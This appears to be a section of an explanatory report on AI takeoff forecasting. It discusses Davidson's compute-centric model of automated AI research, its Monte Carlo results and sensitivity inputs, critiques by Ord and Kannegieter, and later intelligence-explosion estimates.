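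Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful. That is a good reason to expect more than the efficiency estimates imply, but it gives no number to put in the equation. (Ord also uses r for the exponent 1 + lambda − beta. Its threshold is 1 as well, but Davidson's 1.25 without a parallelisation penalty corresponds to 1.2 on Ord's scale.)

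Ord's main objection is that the equations treat feedback as continuous, so an improvement adds to the workforce the moment someone finds it. In practice, AI has to design, train and deploy a successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period. Software can then still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each generation improves.

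Physical limits would prevent infinite growth anyway, so the objection matters more for the speed of progress. Training a leading model can take three months or more. For software to double every two weeks, each new model would have to be several doublings better than the last, or the improvements would have to work without training a new model from scratch. Some would, such as code that runs existing models more efficiently, or further training of an existing model. More efficient training could also shorten the runs. How far these methods can go is unknown.

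### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

Davidson's condition applies once AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a version for partial automation and applies it to current systems. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

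As of February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Claude models gained 16 points between then and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Taken at face value, this is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and newer models seem to add more per point than older ones did.

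The threshold depends on r. If r is 1.7, as the 4.5-month doubling time would imply, the threshold falls from 15% to about 9% per point. The engineers' estimate would then put the loop almost exactly at the threshold.

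## How much the loops change the forecasts

Davidson estimated the effect of automation by running the same forecast with and without it. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the work and about 5 years if AI takes over tasks as it becomes able to do them. His simpler estimate without automation is 8 years. After wake-up, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then by about 0.4 once developers can't devote a larger share of the world's chips to that run. The average is about 0.5, so a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes 8 years to cross. The simulation without automation takes longer because it includes bottlenecks and delays that the simpler estimate ignores, so comparing the two simulations is what isolates the effect of automation.

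The research loops account for only part of the seven years. Automation also makes the wider economy grow faster, which pays for larger training runs. If world output grows by 7% a year instead of 3%, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this growth from that of automated research, but Davidson regarded faster hardware and software progress as the main effect.

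The simulation also brings AGI closer than Bio Anchors does.

| FLOP to train AGI, 2020 algorithms | Gap, orders of magnitude | Bio Anchors date | Takeoff model date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to help from AI that falls short of AGI and about two to faster growth in spending. Other changes moved the date later. The dates understate the difference, because full automation of cognitive work is harder to achieve than the transformative AI that Cotra was forecasting.

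### The Monte Carlo analysis

Because the inputs are uncertain, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times with different values, a method known as Monte Carlo analysis. For most inputs, Davidson chose a conservative value (slower takeoff), a best guess and an aggressive value (faster takeoff). Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They drew the compute needed for AGI from Cotra's distribution, raised tenfold.

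Some inputs were correlated. Fast growth in spending on software research usually came with fast growth in spending on hardware research, and a high requirement for AGI tended to come with a wide gap. If a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the program kept the AGI requirement and redrew the other inputs.

This table gives takeoff times in years for runs that reach AGI before 2100. The last column comes from a second analysis with a much lower AGI requirement.

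| Percentile | Main analysis | Median requirement of 1e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 |

The median is below the 5 years of the best-guess scenario for two reasons. The redraws rule out wide gaps when AGI is easy to train, since AI would then already be automating a lot of work. This lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens takeoff to about 4 years. Allowing that AI research may be easier to automate than other work removes roughly another year. The median is 4.3 years when measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research, because that count starts earlier.

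Most of the acceleration comes just before full automation. These are the median doubling times, in years:

| Years before full automation | Software | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Software goes from doubling every three years to doubling about every ten weeks. Davidson thought simulated world output grew too fast, because the simulation includes no delays in putting AI to use.

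The main analysis puts the median date for full automation at 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the interactive site, gives 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. It doesn't explain the two-year difference, which is small compared with the range of takeoff lengths, 0.8 to 12.5 years.

### The most influential inputs

Davidson also moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranked these as the most important for takeoff time:

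1. the compute needed to train AGI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the parallelisation penalty
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how tightly the tasks left to people limit research
7. how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run

Numbers 3 to 6 are part of the feedback loops. The top two determine how much progress is needed and also affect how early AI starts helping with research.

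The last input accounts for AI often doing better with more time to think. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time developers can train AGI, they should have enormous compute for running AI, so a less capable system that thinks for longer might do the same work. Davidson guessed that this could make the necessary training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller. Including this effect brings AGI forward by about five years in the best-guess scenario.

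The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected to changing one input at a time, because its effect may depend on the others. Later results for the parallelisation penalty, lambda, show this dependence. Kannegieter (2023), in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds*, lowered lambda from 0.7 to 0.1, so that doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 7% instead of 62%. With best-guess settings, this delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who made the same change found a delay of two years with aggressive settings and three with their own.

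A lambda of 0.1 is extreme, and Kannegieter left the returns to research unchanged, although a larger penalty in the historical data would imply higher returns. Davidson replied that the penalty should also be smaller for AI than for people, because a growing field has to hire less able researchers, whereas copies of an AI are all equally able. If crowding were severe, developers could run fewer copies at higher speed.

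### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

Suppose AGI takes 1e36 effective FLOP to train. With a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks after a training run of 1e32. With a gap of 7, AI reaches that point at 1e29, years earlier. The wider gap makes takeoff longer, but AGI arrives sooner because AI helps with more of the research leading up to it. With the narrower gap, people do nearly all of that research until shortly before AGI.

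This relationship depends partly on how the code spaces out the easier tasks. The code places the 5% level about 1.36 times as many orders of magnitude below AGI as the 20% level. If someone decides that the hardest tasks are harder than they thought, and so raises the AGI requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 while leaving the 20% level at 1e32, the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks falls from about 4e30 to 3e29. Wake-up then comes roughly two and a half years earlier. This result comes from the code rather than from evidence about AI, since harder tasks at the top don't imply easier ones at the bottom.

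The relationship also holds only if everything else stays the same. If takeoff is slow because AI is hard to fit into real work, the same difficulty could weaken the research loops. Widening the gap to 7, tightening the bottleneck (rho) from −0.5 to −1.25 and removing the option of longer thinking together make both takeoff slower and AGI later.

### What the model leaves out

The simulation has no input for training data or for the environments where AI learns by trial and error. Kannegieter argued that data could get worse as AI-written text fills the web, and that copyright lawsuits could remove books and images from training sets. Davidson accepted that takeoff would be slower if good data took a long time to produce, but thought that AI-generated data might eventually be better than random web text.

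Davidson gave a fuller answer in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Better algorithms achieve the same results with less data as well as less compute, so software progress doesn't require ever more data. Data quality is a harder problem, because developers now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, and once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself. Davidson expects this to slow every later step by about the same proportion. If steps that would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so progress still accelerates.

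That conclusion fails if good data becomes proportionately harder to make at each level. Forethought also accepts that data could delay the stage before AI matches human researchers. Much of the takeoff in the 2023 model happens in that stage, so the reply supports fast progress after AGI more than it supports the three-year median.

Kannegieter also doubted that scaling up 2020-style models would ever give them reliable abstract reasoning, and therefore expected AI to assist people rather than replace them until someone made a breakthrough. Davidson thought abstraction might come with scale, though he agreed that new algorithms might be necessary. The objection looks weaker now that the best model in TasteVal designs AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. But developers changed their training methods in the meantime, so this result doesn't show that scale alone was enough.

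The simulation also leaves out delays in deployment. AI starts work as soon as it is capable enough and there are chips to run it, and the people it replaces move to other tasks immediately. Davidson tried to account for some of the delay with a smaller gap. The reviewer objected that a delay changes the course of takeoff as well as its length, because it limits how fast growth can become, as the generation time does in Ord's argument. Davidson expected slow reallocation of workers to matter less in AI research than elsewhere. AI might automate the whole trucking industry, but he didn't expect it to take over an entire job within AI research while people still did the others.

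Kannegieter also argued that slow deployment would hold back economic growth and leave less money for research. Davidson agreed that his growth figures were unrealistic, but replied that the fraction of output invested in AI matters much more than total output.

The assumption of smooth progress could make the forecast too slow. The reviewer wouldn't have been shocked if a new prompting method or architecture had led to AGI within a few years. The example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Davidson gave about a 6% chance of a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Developers have since built reasoning models on chain of thought, which helped keep progress going when good web text became scarce but didn't automate everything at once.

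Companies in the simulation don't base their spending on expected profits, which Davidson called "a significant weakness". The assumed path of investment also leaves out political shocks. Kannegieter estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, would delay AGI by 20 months, and cited a forecast of a 40% chance of invasion by 2035. Together these figures imply an expected delay of eight months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

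Davidson adjusted the Monte Carlo results by eye to allow for these limitations. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because of possible jumps, and generally lengthened takeoff by about 30% because of delays and the work of gathering data. His final estimates of takeoff length were 0.3 years at the 10th percentile, 3 at the median and 20 at the 90th. The adjustments hardly moved the median but made both extremes more likely.

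### The 2023 inputs and later events

The reviewer wanted Davidson to test the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the following decade. Events since 2023 provide a partial test of the model's inputs, several of which were too low.

Davidson expected global spending on AI computation to double about every three years after wake-up, and FLOP per dollar to double about as often at first. Together, these would increase the amount of computation bought about 1.6-fold a year. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, even though he put wake-up at around 2034 in his central scenario. His software input doubled every 2.5 years, while a mid-range recent estimate is a doubling every eight months.

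If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, software triples, and the largest run keeps the same share of the world's chips, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It would then cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude in four years, instead of the eight in Davidson's simple estimate. AI already contributes to recent software progress, so the four-year figure includes some automation, but it leaves out any further acceleration. Growth in computing capacity could slow, since spending can't outpace the economy forever.

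The AGI requirement may be too high as well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Extending that trend from the largest training run of mid-2022 gives roughly 1.5e27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and six years of software efficiency tripling every year raises that to about 1e30 effective FLOP. At that level, with Davidson's central inputs, AI is only beginning to automate anything. A commenter on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* ran the model with an AGI requirement of 3e29, and in that run AI does 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. By Davidson's formula, automating 32% of tasks makes research about 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Engineers at Anthropic report becoming four times as productive. Even if they exaggerate considerably, the lower requirement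 seems closer to what has happened.

### Later forecasts

Davidson's later work starts about where the 2023 takeoff ends. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, he and Tom Houlden (2025) asked what happens once AI fully automates AI research. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of AI progress here includes the usual gains from both software and extra compute.

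In 2023, Davidson expected superintelligence (AI far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks) to follow AGI in less than a year. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimate is easier to interpret because it measures progress against a known pace, but it is no more precise. They called their model "extremely basic" and had little confidence in its exact numbers. Epoch AI's Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions in the wider debate are less reliable than most people realise.

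The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, instead measures from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan reports that the group estimates this will take 1.5 years if nobody slows development down. That is shorter than Davidson's median of 2.9 years, but the two periods only partly overlap. An AI that can do all software engineering is probably well past Davidson's 20% mark, and outperforming the best experts is harder than matching ordinary professionals.

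In Gan's economic model of this period, research becomes ten times as fast between the two milestones for the same amount of compute. Compute doubles every six months. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, and better AI stopped speeding it up after the first milestone, the period would last about 30 months instead of 18. The feedback therefore makes this period about 1.7 times as fast, compared with about 2.5 times in Davidson's takeoff. The effect is smaller partly because the AI Futures Project starts counting after AI has taken over the coding, so its baseline already includes much of the gain from automation.
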